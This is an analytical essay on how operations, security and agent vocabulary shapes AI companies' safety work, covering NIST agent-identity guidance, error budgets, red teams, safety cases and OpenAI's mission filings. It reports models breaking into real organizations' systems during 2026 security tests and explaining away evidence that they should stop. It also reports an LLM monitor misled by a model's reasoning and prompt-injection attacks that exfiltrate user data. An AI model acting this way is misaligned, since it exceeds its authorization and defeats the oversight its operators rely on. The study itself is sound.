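The comparison is limited because a contractor arrives with interests that the bank must work around, while a developer's training produces whatever a model has in place of interests. The developer can also copy the model and test it thousands of times, which no employer can do with a manager. But the human version of the problem remains when software does the work. Whatever the model is like, a vendor that earns a fee for each closed complaint has a reason to sell the bank a system that closes complaints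 without reading them.

### A product that takes actions

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists three components of an agent: a model, tools that let it act, and instructions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. Neither description mentions utility or separate interests.

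A product of this kind might read a complaint, look up the customer's account, issue a refund, write a reply and close the case. The bank needs to know whose authority the product is using, what it can access, what it did and who is liable for its mistakes.

| Meaning of "agent" | Central safety problem | Usual remedies | What could go wrong at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something that takes the action with the highest expected utility | Specifying the right objective | Better objectives; learning what people value | The system closes complaints unread because only closed complaints count |
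| Someone who acts for a principal but has separate interests | Aligning incentives | Contracts, bonuses, monitoring | The contractor skimps on work the bank can't see |
| A product that uses tools over many steps | Managing identity, permissions, logs and liability | Credentials, access limits, records, a responsible person | A fraudulent email tricks the system into sending out someone's bank statements |

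Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Even if the bank gave its product a unique identity, restricted it to complaint files and logged every step, the product could still act within its permissions and close every complaint without reading it.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to look for safety inside the agent. They draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as an emergent property that arises from how a system's parts interact, including people, procedures and infrastructure as well as software. In her account, accidents happen when nobody adequately enforces limits on how the whole system develops and operates.

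They also distinguish two reasons why an objective might be hard to specify. Under normative uncertainty, the right standard exists and the system has to learn it, whereas under normative indeterminacy, the people involved haven't agreed on a standard. For example, the bank may consider a complaint settled once it has replied, while the customer wants the money back and the regulator wants the bank to fix the cause. They have to negotiate a standard, and more data on their preferences won't produce one.

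Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to give people ways to object to a system's specification. At the bank, this might mean a phone line that a person answers and a clerk who can reopen a case. If the bank has dismissed all its clerks, the same software is more dangerous, because no one is left to notice that it closes complaints unread.

This view explains something the others miss, but it is harder to act on. A manager can quickly check whether a product has too many permissions, but not whether everyone it affects has had a fair say. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* is also a conceptual paper and doesn't measure whether organizations that follow its advice have fewer accidents.

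### Guidance for models and guidance for agents

Developers publish some advice for deployers who use a model to produce text and some for deployers who let it act. OpenAI and Anthropic maintain both kinds, so readers can compare them.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* is mostly about what a model writes. It is still current, since its sample code uses GPT-5.6, a 2026 model. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* and Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* cover agents.

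| Topic | Guidance for models | Guidance for agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None | Containers, virtual machines, limits on files and network access | Entered |
| Permissions | None for the model itself | Access only to what the task requires | Entered |
| Prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an outsider's instructions) | One of several things to test | A main reason for the security measures | Grew |
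| Credentials | Revoke leaked keys | Keep keys where the agent can't see them | Grew |
| Records | An identifier for each user, to help trace abuse | Logs of network traffic, decisions and results | Grew |
| Human review | A person checks an output before anyone uses it | A person or policy approves an action before it happens | Changed |
| Hallucination, bias and offensive output | A warning to test for them | Not mentioned by name | Vanished |
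| Reports from users | An easy way to report problems, which a person monitors | None | Vanished |

The topics in the last two rows have disappeared from particular pages about agents, not from everything the companies publish. Those pages have narrower subjects, and their readers can consult the companies' other pages too. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* still offers advice on false statements, such as giving its model Claude permission to admit uncertainty. OpenAI's practical guide tells readers to check that they need an agent at all, since simpler software may be enough.

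Two versions of the same page make a fairer comparison. An older version of Anthropic's advice on jailbreaks and prompt injections, which recommends the 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku as a filter, describes both as attempts by users to get inappropriate content. The current version, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, divides the attacks into two categories with different threat models and adds advice on untrusted content from tools.

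This changes whom the advice protects. The user is the attacker in the older version but may be the victim in the newer kind of attack, as when an email tricks a model into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to a thief. OpenAI gives this example and calls defending against prompt injection a core focus.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, launched an initiative on agents on February 17, 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises that people will adopt agents widely and "with confidence", that agents will act securely for their users, and that they will work smoothly with one another. It also promises to cement American dominance in the technology. The announcement presents a lack of confidence in agents' reliability as a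 problem because it could lead to "stunted adoption".

NIST's initiative on AI agents supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. The program's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), adds that NIST will develop security evaluations to help consumers compare products.

Booth and colleagues had published their concept paper twelve days before the launch. Most of their questions to the public fall under headings from identity management, the branch of computer security that controls who can use what:

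- **Identification:** how can a company tell agents apart from one another and from people?
- **Authentication:** how does an agent prove which one it is?
- **Authorization:** what may the agent do, and how does a person delegate authority to it?
- **Auditing and non-repudiation:** how can a company keep records that nobody can alter or plausibly deny?
- **Prompt injection:** how can a company prevent these attacks, or limit the damage?

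The proposed project excludes systems that use only a language model and its training data. At least initially, it also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. A bank could therefore learn how to manage its own agent, but not how to handle a stranger's agent that files a thousand false complaints.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Two industry coalitions asked for records good enough to reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility for it (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). They warned that without such accountability, trust in purchases made by agents would erode.

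In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on these comments to list bad practices among deployers. People share their own passwords with agents, so nobody can tell afterward whether the person or the agent acted. They also give agents permanent keys, which work for anyone who steals them, and far more access than a task requires. NIST recommends instead treating each agent as a "first-class" entity with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates it. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

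Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. Dobbe and colleagues' approach would include them from the start, because it counts everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, whether or not they have an account on it.

### Did the word or the technology change the priorities?

The obvious explanation for all this is that the technology changed. A chatbot that only writes text can't delete a database, so its deployer doesn't need to decide which databases it can reach. Anthropic tells engineers that each running agent is a long-lived process tied to files and other local data, unlike an ordinary request to a model. Clinton (2026) writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that security leaders now have to approve uses that didn't exist a few months earlier. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy head of security,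 and the company profits from selling agents, but nobody seriously disputes that the products can do more than they could before.

The dates support this explanation. AI researchers had used "agent" for decades without writing much about passwords. If the word had been enough to make identity a priority, the advice should have appeared in the 1990s. NIST's concept paper came in 2026, after OpenAI gave developers a standard way to connect its models to tools in June 2023 and Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024.

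The remedies also existed without the word "agent". SPIFFE, one of the standards that NIST recommends, issues identities to "workloads", a term for running software that doesn't suggest a person. OAuth, which NIST also recommends, already let people give one service limited access to their data on another. NIST writes that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. A company that called its product an "automated workload" would have needed much the same protections.

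The backgrounds of the people who did the work may matter more than the word "agent". Ryan Galluzzo, a co-author of the concept paper, leads NIST's digital identity program, and his co-author Bill Fisher has worked on access control and digital driver's licenses. It isn't surprising that they saw agents as an identity problem, whereas labor economists might have asked about incentives.

One part of the concept paper recalls the older meanings of "agent". Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might "convey the intent of its actions" and how to record that intent reliably. People don't ask about the intent of a payroll program, which follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. An AI agent works out its steps as it goes, so even this question may come from the technology rather than from the word "agent".

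The technology explains the topics added to the guidance much better than the topics dropped from it. A system that can issue refunds can still state false facts or treat some customers worse than others, and its ability to act makes both problems more serious. Accuracy and bias may be missing because "agent" brings to mind an employee with access permissions, or because security engineers wrote the agent pages and other teams handle those subjects. The second explanation seems likelier, since the companies kept their advice on accuracy and bias elsewhere. If so, the main effect of the label was to help determine which department wrote the advice.

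### Who gets the credit and the blame

The word "agent" may affect responsibility more directly. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with an AI system, for $432,500. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, starts from this sale. In the first of its two studies, the way people divided credit and responsibility varied with how humanlike they considered AI.

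That difference could have come from the people rather than the language, so the second study was an experiment. Participants read about an artwork and the people behind it. The text described the AI to some participants as a tool the artist used and to others as an agent that created the work. Participants who read the agent version held the artist less responsible and the technologist who developed the system more responsible.

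If the result carries over to business, people might blame a bank less for a lost refund when it faults "our agent" than when it faults "our software", and they might blame the developer more. That is a large extrapolation from a study in which people with nothing at stake read a short story about art. The versions of the story also differed by more than one word, so the study is evidence about humanlike descriptions in general rather than any single word.

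Courts have contracts and precedents to guide them, and may give less weight to such descriptions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal considered a case in which Air Canada's website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this suggestion and ordered the airline to pay.

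Deployers can also decide in advance who answers for an agent. Enterprise Security Tech quotes an executive who wants every agent to have a human owner who approves what it may do and which risks it may take. A customer might still blame the agent, but the bank would know which person to ask about it.

### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think permissions and owners are not enough. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rank systems by how much control the user gives up. The lowest level is a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses tools and, higher still, whole sequences of steps. At the top, it writes and runs its own code beyond any limits people set in advance.

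"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that the risks to people increase with each level of autonomy, and that many of the benefits are available without full autonomy. One example is from 1980, when American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked other warning systems and found that the alarm was false, but a fully autonomous system might have acted on it.

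NIST's August post can be used to answer Mitchell, although it wasn't written for that purpose. An agent that keeps asking for permission trains its user to click "allow" without reading. Hackers already exploit this habit by sending people login requests until they approve one. This kind of human control can leave a record of approval even when the person didn't really judge the action. Clinton adds that if security leaders refuse requests for agents, employees use them anyway, where nobody can monitor them.

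These are good arguments against relying on constant approvals, but weaker ones for full autonomy. The officers in 1980 could check independent evidence, but a user facing a pop-up window usually can't. A bank could ask for approval only for large refunds, show the clerk the original complaint, and block any other action that isn't on a fixed list. OpenAI gives similar advice for cybersecurity work, and also recommends that the system refuse an action if the reviewer doesn't respond in time.

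An agent inside limits like these is not fully autonomous in Mitchell's sense, even if it works for days without asking anyone. The practical disagreement is therefore partly about whether the limits will hold. In 2026, several companies' models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The disagreement is also about whether refusing to build something remains an option. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to identify, authorize and audit agents, but not whether there are agents that nobody should deploy. That question would not fit a project on "accelerating the adoption" of agent identity, and NIST chose that title before it asked for comments.

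## Operations language: incidents, monitoring and acceptable failure

A bank that uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints has to keep the agent running day and night. People who run websites and payment systems have done this kind of work for decades and have their own vocabulary for it. Google developed much of that vocabulary under the name site reliability engineering.

| Term | In an online service | At an AI company |
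|---|---|---|
| Incident | An unplanned event that disrupts the service, with someone in charge until it is over | Also a case of misuse, or a model that acts outside its limits |
| Monitoring | Automatic measurement of errors and delays, with alerts | Also automatic review of what models write and do |
| Guardrail | A limit that keeps a mistake from spreading | An automatic check on a model's input, output or use of tools |
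| Escalation | Passing a problem to someone with more authority or expertise | Also passing a case to lawyers or the police |
| Service target, or service level objective | The share of requests that must succeed, such as 99.9 percent | Usually the speed and availability of the model |
| Error budget | The number of failures that the target permits | Usually the same |

### How the words reached AI companies

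Three kinds of staff brought this vocabulary with them, and job advertisements show what each contributed.

Reliability engineers brought service targets to AI safety organizations. Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, AI Reliability Engineering* describes a job setting these targets for the systems that train and run its models, and leading the response when one fails. Empllo's *Software Engineer, AI Reliability*, a copy of a similar Anthropic advertisement, also includes the safeguard models that check for dangerous requests, so these safety filters have to stay available like the other services.

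Security teams brought in the term "incident commander" for the person who coordinates everyone's work during an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both have teams called Detection and Response. The effective altruism movement's website lists Anthropic's *Incident Manager, Detection and Response* under "AI safety & policy" as well as "Information security", so someone looking for a career in AI safety may learn the vocabulary of computer security.

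"Trust and safety" is the internet industry's name for keeping fraud, harassment and child abuse material off a platform. Anthropic's job advert *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* puts the phrase in parentheses after the department's name. Another Anthropic advert, *Incident Response Manager, Enforcement*, offers $310,000 to $375,000 a year for someone to run the on-call rota, write step-by-step instructions for it and manage referrals to the police. OpenAI has analysts working shifts around the clock, according to LegalTechRoles' *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst*.

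Companies combine these vocabularies when they release a model. Anthropic's job posting *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* asks for someone to run a "war room" on launch day, prepare procedures for undoing the launch, and keep the safety filters within their computing budget. At OpenAI, the Safety Engineering team turns "safety ideas into reliable, scalable systems".

A job advertisement is better evidence of a company's operative goals than a mission statement, because the company has to pay whoever it hires. But a service with millions of users needs people on call whatever its managers think about AI safety. The advertisements show how safety organizations picked up operations language, though they can't show that safety teams would have done different work without it.

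### Ten thousand permitted failures

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability, argues that a service can be too reliable. Someone whose phone works 99 percent of the time can't tell whether a website works 99.99 or 99.999 percent of the time, and the extra reliability costs money and delays new features. Google therefore treats a service's reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum.

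Product managers set a reliability target for each quarter, and automatic monitoring counts the failures. Developers may release new versions as long as some of the error budget remains. If they use it up, releases stop while engineers make the system more robust. This settles a long-standing conflict between developers, whose managers reward speed, and reliability engineers, whose managers reward stability. Google adds that an error budget works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch. A team that keeps running out of budget may also choose a looser target.

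An error budget can make reliability an operative goal because it can delay a release. Whether it can do the same for safety depends on which failures count against the budget.

Suppose a service has a target of 99.9 percent and handles 10 million requests in a quarter. The target permits

10,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 10,000 failures.

If each failure costs someone $10, the permitted loss is $100,000. Now suppose that one failure in a million causes $10 billion of harm. The expected loss from these rare failures is

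10,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × $10,000,000,000 = $100,000,000.

The expected loss is now a thousand times larger, but the target and the monitoring display are the same. The chance of a disaster in any one quarter is only about 1 percent, so the team could easily meet its target for twenty years without one and conclude that the target was strict enough. To bring the expected loss back to $100,000 through reliability alone, the team would have to allow only 10 failures in 10 million requests, a target of 99.9999 percent. It might be much cheaper to find out what makes the rare failure different, but a team that only counts failures has no reason to investigate.

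An ordinary availability measure counts some of the worst outcomes as successes, such as a model promptly answering a request for help with a weapon. If the safety filter crashes overnight, the engineer on call can shut down the service, which uses up the error budget, or let requests through unfiltered, which saves it. A company can avoid this incentive if someone thinks to count unfiltered answers as failures.

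Google recognizes part of the problem. In its example of an app that stores people's contacts, engineers should fix profile pictures that sometimes fail to load while the app keeps running, but they may need to shut the app down if it shows one person's private contacts to another. Google also notes that the makers of safety-critical systems usually build the tolerable risk into the definition of the product. The method's inventors didn't propose using it to decide how many catastrophes to allow.

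An error budget suits failures that are frequent, similar in severity, quick to show up and easy to fix, such as slow answers or harmless questions that a filter wrongly blocks. It hides harms that are rare and enormous, that take months to appear, or that fall on people who never used the service and so sent no requests to count.

### Reliable and unsafe

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose work Dobbe and colleagues draw on, has long argued that engineers confuse reliability with safety. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, written by someone who has worked in reliability for more than thirty years, quotes her view that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The article agrees that an operation can be reliable and unsafe but still maintains that the two properties are correlated.

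*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that employees may make a system less safe by doing their jobs very reliably in pursuit of a goal other than safety. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA managers said that safety came first, but all shuttle employees were given screensavers that counted down to the deadline for an International Space Station launch.

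Monitoring can also exist without making anyone safer. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared a well-known list of technical safety problems with real accidents. One was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while its operator was looking at a phone. The accident comes under the list's heading of "safe exploration", which means avoiding harm while a system is still learning. That heading draws attention to how the car learned rather than how Uber supervised its operators. Uber's managers could review recordings of the operators but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

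For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. One product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. They also asked the interviewees for their first impressions of two safety engineering methods that differ in much the same way.

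Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis on the space shuttle and nuclear plants. Analysts list the ways each part of a system could fail, typically score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A slow answer might score 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 and a catastrophe 10 × 1 × 5 = 50, so the slow answer would get attention first. Careful analysts therefore look at severity separately, but the ranking itself has the same weakness as the error budget.

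System-theoretic process analysis, which comes from Leveson's work, starts with the losses people want to prevent. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators, and ask which actions would be unsafe if taken, not taken or taken at the wrong time. This lets them find dangers even when no component fails. Interviewees saw advantages in both methods, though they had heard only about five minutes of explanation of each.

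### Red teams and safety cases

AI companies have also borrowed two practices for finding out whether a system is dangerous before an accident happens.

Military planners use a red team to play the enemy. The exercise is useful only if the team is free to embarrass the people who made the plan, and if a commander will change the plan when it fails. Computer security practitioners added a written agreement on which systems the testers may attack, because attacking them without the owner's permission would be a crime.

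At AI companies, red-teaming can mean trying to make a model misbehave, testing what it could do for an attacker, or setting it to attack the company's own defenses. Anthropic now tells unreleased models to try to escape from their test environments so that engineers can repair the weak points, which keeps red-teaming's original purpose. Less of its original independence remains, because the company often chooses the testers and decides what to do about their findings. The written scope was also missing at least once, with serious results. In the tests behind Anthropic's 2026 disclosures, models were told to break into a target but not which systems were off limits. In August 2026 Anthropic began asking outside testers to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt.

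The safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough, developed in the nuclear industry and spread to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. British offshore operators then needed the regulator to accept their safety case before they could operate.

Even with a regulator, writing the safety case can become an end in itself. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Its writers had assumed that the aircraft was safe and had missed the main dangers. Leveson similarly criticizes safety cases in general, because someone asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander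 and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases but consider this one credible.

AI companies kept the written argument of a safety case, but mostly without a regulator who can reject it. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which replaced safety cases in its policy, get some outside review, but the company decides whether to go ahead.

### One set of break-ins, two descriptions

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security exercises. It later found a fourth. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,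 the company that built the tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were part of the exercise. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and described two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

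| | A misconfigured environment | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A test that should have been sealed was open to the internet | Models discounted signs that their targets were real, or attacked anyway |
| Remedy | Sealed environments, a stated scope, live monitoring, rules for outside testers | Training that rewards stopping, repairs to flawed training tasks, new behavioral tests |
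| Who does the work | Security and infrastructure engineers; staff who manage vendors | Researchers who train models and audit their alignment |
| Sign of success | No test reaches the internet by accident | A model stops even when the connection is open |

Anthropic changed its description in response to evidence. Researchers reran the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. Another case, reported separately by the UK's AI Security Institute, also counts against Anthropic's first description because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet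 access.

The first description fits one of the other models better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clear statement of scope might have prevented the harm.

Only the second description led Anthropic to re-examine one of its own decisions. While training Mythos 5, the company had made one version with some early exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. An engineer investigating why a test environment had an open connection would have had no reason to examine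 this choice.

Anthropic's first choice of words may partly reflect its habits. It wrote that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", an operations custom in which reviewers look for the conditions that made a mistake understandable, so that staff won't hide their errors. A reviewer with this habit might be quick to accept a model's account of what it believed. Anthropic's simpler explanation is that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The operational description was also more comfortable for a company that sells the models.

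Outsiders also used the vocabulary of their own fields. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos treated what both companies disclosed as containment problems, which are the kind a security firm knows how to fix.

Little evidence suggests that the July wording kept Anthropic from working on the models. In the same post, Anthropic said that Mythos 5's behavior fell short and promised more training. Closing a connection takes less time than retraining a model, so the operational repairs would probably have come first under either description.

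The episode also exposed a weakness in the word "monitoring". Google calls its monitoring system a "neutral third party", which is fair for software that counts failed requests. But Anthropic's monitors include language models that read another model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested one of these monitors on the Mythos 5 case, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that can block actions caught the behavior reliably.

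### Owners, deadlines and records

Operations language is most useful for deciding who has to do something, and by when. The people Rismani and colleagues interviewed often lacked that clarity. Some couldn't tell whether researchers or product managers were supposed to check a dataset. Others found a problem but had no power to make anyone fix it, and product teams had little reason to help because their managers judged them on launches. An on-call rota at least assigns someone to respond, which a goal like "make AI beneficial" does not.

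Anthropic's response in July shows how the habit can help. It began its review on a Thursday, stopped all its security tests the same day, identified the three incidents on Friday and notified Irregular on Monday. The published dates let outsiders judge how quickly it acted. The stored transcripts let researchers correct the company's first account of the models' behavior, and METR, which agreed to investigate independently, can use them too.

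Anthropic had carried out a larger reorganization that spring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Judged by budget and headcount, the company's goals had really changed. Anthropic attributes the change to the growing abilities of its models and its heavy use of agents, so the vocabulary probably didn't cause it, though it gave managers a way to tell when a team had finished.

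But the effort left out the tests that other companies ran for Anthropic, where the incidents discovered in July happened. Assigning an owner and a deadline helps only with a danger that someone has already listed. Someone using Leveson's approach would have started with the loss, a model attacking a stranger, and asked who could prevent it and how they would know that a connection was open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew until July, although the earliest incident dated from January.

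Alignment work could still use more of this discipline. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. An operations manager would ask who is responsible for lowering the 30 percent figure, what the target is, and when it must be met. These questions are awkward because any target above zero permits some attacks on strangers, and no finite number of tests can show that the true rate is zero.

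## Companies and nonprofits that reworded their missions

A mission statement describes what an organization's work is for, so when the organization rewrites it, outsiders tend to assume that its goals have changed too. OpenAI is the best-known case in AI, partly because its parent organization is an American charity and has to describe its mission to the tax authorities every year.

### OpenAI's tax filings

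Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions of its mission for 2016 through 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. These descriptions have some legal weight because the tax authorities can use them to judge whether a charity should keep its exemption.

| Tax year | Mission | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" for the greatest likely good of "humanity as a whole", while "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help others build safe AI | Original text, with a promise to share plans openly |
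| 2018–2019 | The same | Dropped the promise to share plans |
| 2020 | The same | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity; develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | OpenAI would now build safe AI itself instead of helping the world to do so |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Added "safely" |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Dropped everything else, including "safely" and "unconstrained" |

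OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 contains a reworded mission statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the return on November 17, 2025, three weeks after OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider the public interest. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the new wording and took it as an explicit signal that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of product safety.

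But the new sentence was about seven years old. OpenAI used almost exactly the same words in its charter, a statement of principles that Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. That month Jack Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, gave Congress a very similar version. OpenAI (2019) repeated the sentence when it set up its first for-profit arm, adding that it would pursue the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.)

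For years, OpenAI had two mission statements, one for the public and one for the tax authorities. When it added "safely" to the tax version, the public version had never contained the word. In 2025 it replaced the tax version with the existing public one, which is much weaker evidence of a new goal than deleting "safely" from the tax version after the restructuring would have been.

Gioino (2026) writes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing, but the texts she reproduces include it only for 2022 and 2023. In filings before 2022, OpenAI mentioned "safe AI technology" in a later sentence. The 2024 return has a shortened mission without the word "safely", but its account of the year's activities still describes the importance of AI "that safely benefits humanity".

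The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is more revealing. OpenAI took on investors in 2019, promising the first of them up to 100 times their money. It kept the phrase in its filings for 2019 through 2023, although the phrase no longer described the business well. OpenAI deleted it more than six years after the business had changed.

### A mission with legal consequences

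The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the 2025 restructuring because they supervise charities. They agreed not to, on conditions that make the mission's wording matter more than before.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only the mission, not shareholders' earnings, when they make decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint those directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change in the company's mission.

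Ebrahim argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because the mission doesn't mention it. This is a better argument than his claim about signals. Suppose a model could speed up medical research but might also help an attacker. A director who wants to release it can say that the medical benefits to humanity outweigh the danger. Under the 2022 wording, someone could at least have replied that the mission was to benefit humanity safely.

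How much difference this would make in court is unclear. OpenAI must keep publishing the charter, which promises "the research required to make AGI safe", as its guide to carrying out the mission. The nonprofit also appoints the whole board, whatever its share of the profits. Ebrahim therefore confuses ownership with control when writing that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control because it holds only 26 percent of the shares.

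The arrangement's weaker point is the overlap between the two boards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, found in September 2026 that every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. California required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the same requirement. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* reports that Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee on September 9. His appointment would meet the requirement if he stays off the company's board.

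The campaign also found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help the committee's part-time members. The same tax return that dropped "safely" lists one employee for 2024 and about $7.6 million in grants. One has to look at the company to find OpenAI's operative goals.

### Safety teams and computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent, over four years, of the computing power it had secured by then. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more computing power.

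One of them said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and gave the team 20 of them, spread evenly over four years, or 5 a year. If the company's total doubled every year, the team's share would fall from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth, and OpenAI could still say it had kept its promise. By this account, the team received even less than this calculation would have given it.

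OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned, and reassigned about 25 people. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach with more testing of models already in development and less theory about future ones.

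OpenAI made this promise in one of the two tax years when its official mission included the word "safely", and broke the promise before removing the word.

OpenAI later disbanded Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team as well and moved its work into other departments. Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*).

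In early 2026 it also closed its Mission Alignment team. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls this team Superalignment's successor, which would make the closure a serious retreat from technical research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a team of seven people whose job was to promote the company's stated mission. "Alignment" in the team's name seems to have meant keeping the company true to its mission, whereas in "Superalignment" it meant controlling AI systems. If Platformer is right, the closure is better evidence of how OpenAI treats its mission statement than of how it treats its research.

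In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, Mia Glaese. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a team that reports to the head of research has less power to block a product. Both could be true, since people who take part in decisions earlier may find it harder to object later.

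OpenAI's head of safety systems left during the reorganization. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several more departures, including that of the head of ethics after less than a year. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the dangers of its models, soon after disclosing that some of those models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

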